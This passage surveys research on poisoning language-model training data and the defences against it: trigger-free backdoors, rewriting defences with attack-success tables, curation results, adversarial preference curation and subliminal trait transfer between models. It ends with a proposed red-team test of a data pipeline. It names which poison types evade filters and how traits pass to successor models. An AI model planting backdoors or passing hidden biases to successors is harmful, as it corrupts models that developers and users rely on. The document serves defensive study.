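The attack in *PoisonForge* trains a model to insert a particular name, place or year when it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem, so there is no trigger phrase for a filter to look for. One language model wrote the poisoned examples, and another scored how naturally the inserted word fitted, so that the researchers could keep the least noticeable version. They added ten of these examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. Averaged over all variants of the attack, the models inserted the word in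 38.8% of poems. With the variant that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models inserted it more than 70% of the time.

### Comparison with trusted data

Operators can also test new data against trusted examples. RONI does this for spam filters, and methods based on small verified subsets do it for data from several sources. These tests detect poison only if it causes errors on the trusted examples or makes its source look different from them. A backdoor may do neither, and standard tests did not reveal the one Hu and colleagues planted.

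The web as a whole has no trusted copy to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This should work against someone who buys a single expired domain, but it would work badly against the Pravda network, which has 88 websites, unless whoever collects the training data could tell that those sites belong together.

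### Rewriting documents before training

A language model can rewrite each document before another model trains on it, keeping the meaning but changing the words. Developers already do this to improve the quality of web text. Rewriting could also disable a backdoor that depends on an exact string, by removing that string before training.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data containing five kinds of backdoor. For each example, their method finds similar harmless examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They then fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the rewritten data. The table shows how often the backdoors worked, averaged over all attacks and models.

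| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples as a guide | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% |
| Best defence without rewriting | 49.0% |

In one experiment, rewriting increased total training and testing time by 38.5%. Models fine-tuned on rewritten data did at least as well on ordinary benchmarks, but the attack still worked 31% of the time, which is a serious problem.

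Poison without a trigger was also hard to remove. Halloran and Bhatt mixed 2% harmful examples into a set of 5,000. The four models then complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting with trusted examples reduced this to between 26% and 35%. Before the attack, the two Llama models had complied with less than 3%.

Graf and colleagues tested how well different kinds of planted text survive rewriting. They took pages that had passed the Dolma 3 filters and had a language model paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how much of the poison survived. Its last column combines this with the 0.13% chance of getting past the earlier stages to give the number of random pages an attacker would have to try to get 250 poisoned documents through.

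| Planted text | Survived rewriting | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% | 16 million |
| A trigger followed by a repeated question | 1.0% | 19 million |
| A trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% | 2.9 million |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 290,000 |

Rewriting therefore works well against artificial strings but poorly against claims in plain language, as one would expect, since a good paraphrase preserves what a text claims. Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a careful rewriter might well keep. When Graf and colleagues tested the trigger for harmful answers, 70% of the answers survived rewriting, although the trigger usually didn't.

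### The best case for curation

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, gives some of the strongest evidence that curation can shape what a model learns. The researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Łucki and colleagues studied models from which developers had tried to remove such knowledge after training, and found them far less resistant.

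This supports refitting from scratch on filtered data, since a model can't retain what it never learned. But the task was easier than removing poison, because the researchers knew which subject to look for and nobody had written the documents to get past their filter. A filter for dangerous knowledge can also work if it misses some documents, because a model needs many of them to learn a technical subject well. Missing a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to make a filter against backdoors fail.

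The strongest practical case for curation is that its methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. Delay works against short-lived edits, hashes against changes to old data, removing comments against text planted on other people's websites, and rewriting against artificial triggers. To evade all of them, an attacker has to publish plausible prose on websites that nobody has blocked and keep it there. That is still possible, and the leaked Russian plans describe something similar, but it takes much more work than buying a $60 domain.

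### When users choose the training data

Developers increasingly train new models on the outputs of old ones, often choosing the outputs that users prefer. Earlier research showed that if users choose honestly, repeated retraining moves a model towards what they like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), Wei and Zhang studied what happens when a company recruits people to make misleading choices on a competitor's platform. They designed attacks for a limited budget and showed in experiments that these can push the competitor's model away from what real users want.

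For example, suppose half of a model's summaries are accurate and half are misleading. Users see two at a time and choose one, and the next model's share of accurate summaries matches the share among those chosen. If everyone prefers accuracy, the share of accurate summaries rises to 75% after one refit and 94% after two. If 30% of users are hostile and choose a misleading summary whenever one is shown, the share takes five refits to reach 90%. If 60% are hostile, the share falls to 26% after five refits.

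Few attackers could supply 60% of a large service's users, but on a subject that few people ask about, a small group could easily outnumber everyone else. Curators who look only at the overall quality of the chosen outputs might not notice this. In this example, frequent refits also help whichever side has the majority, because each refit starts from the result of the previous one.

### When old models write or choose the training data

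A poisoned model can also affect its successor without any hostile users, most simply through the visible content of its answers. If it keeps recommending a certain company and the developer trains the next model on those answers, the next model will probably learn to do the same. *PoisonForge* cites work by Chaudhari and colleagues in which a bias planted in one model passed to, and grew stronger in, another model trained on its outputs. As few as 25 poisoned examples were enough to start this.

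Some traits can pass between models through training data that contains no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

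Filtering can't prevent this, because the text contains nothing suspicious. The effect appeared when the two models had the same or very similar starting weights, but generally not when they came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models share their starting weights, training one to imitate any output of the other also moves its weights toward the other's.

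This gives developers who train on an old model's outputs a reason to refit from scratch. Continued training starts from weights closely related to those of the model that generated the data, and hidden traits passed on under those conditions. A new model with random starting weights should be much less exposed to these traits, but it can still learn any bias visible in the text.

An old model has less influence on a new one if it only filters the training data and doesn't write any of it. Its contamination matters if it affects which documents the model keeps. A model with a planted preference for a company might give higher scores to articles that praise the company, and the next model would then train on more of them. A backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command wouldn't normally change how the model scores articles, unless the attacker had also designed it to make the model approve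 any document containing the trigger. Slow poisoning of anomaly detectors also relies on a contaminated model selecting the data for the next round of training.

Rewriting gives an old model more influence, because the next model trains on text the old one wrote. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter was a publicly available model that someone else had modified, so an operator who used it would have to trust everyone who had worked on it. Using a model from an unrelated developer reduces the risk from shared weights, but not the risk that the model was already poisoned.

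### Following planted poison through a real pipeline

Nobody has publicly tested all of this together. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they simulated planting the poison, used the filters of one open dataset and measured the effect on models in a separate experiment. A developer could run a fuller test by having one team plant harmless poison without telling the curators what it is or where to look.

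The planting team would publish documents on its own websites and post comments on other sites with their owners' permission. It would use several kinds of poison, such as a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, an invented fact in ordinary prose and a harmless command described as a routine step in technical notes. Some documents would stay online permanently and others for only an hour, to test the effect of delay. A separate group would keep a sealed list of everything the team had planted and, for comparison, similar phrases that the team had never published.

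After the next refit, the group would count how many planted documents survived crawling, text extraction, filtering and rewriting. It would then test the new model for each planted behaviour, before and after post-training. The curators would also report how much ordinary text they removed, since a filter that deletes most of the web could pass the test without being useful.

The test would have to be large. At a success rate of 0.13%, the team would need to plant about 23,000 pages to expect 30 to survive curation. If it planted 10,000 and none survived, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who planted a million pages at that rate would get about 300 into the training data, which could be enough for a simple backdoor.

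The developer should repeat the test over several refits, with new poison each time and some of the old poison still online. Before the later rounds, the developer should give a second planting team full details of the filters. If this team's documents get past the filters much more often than the first team's, the earlier results depended on keeping the filters secret.
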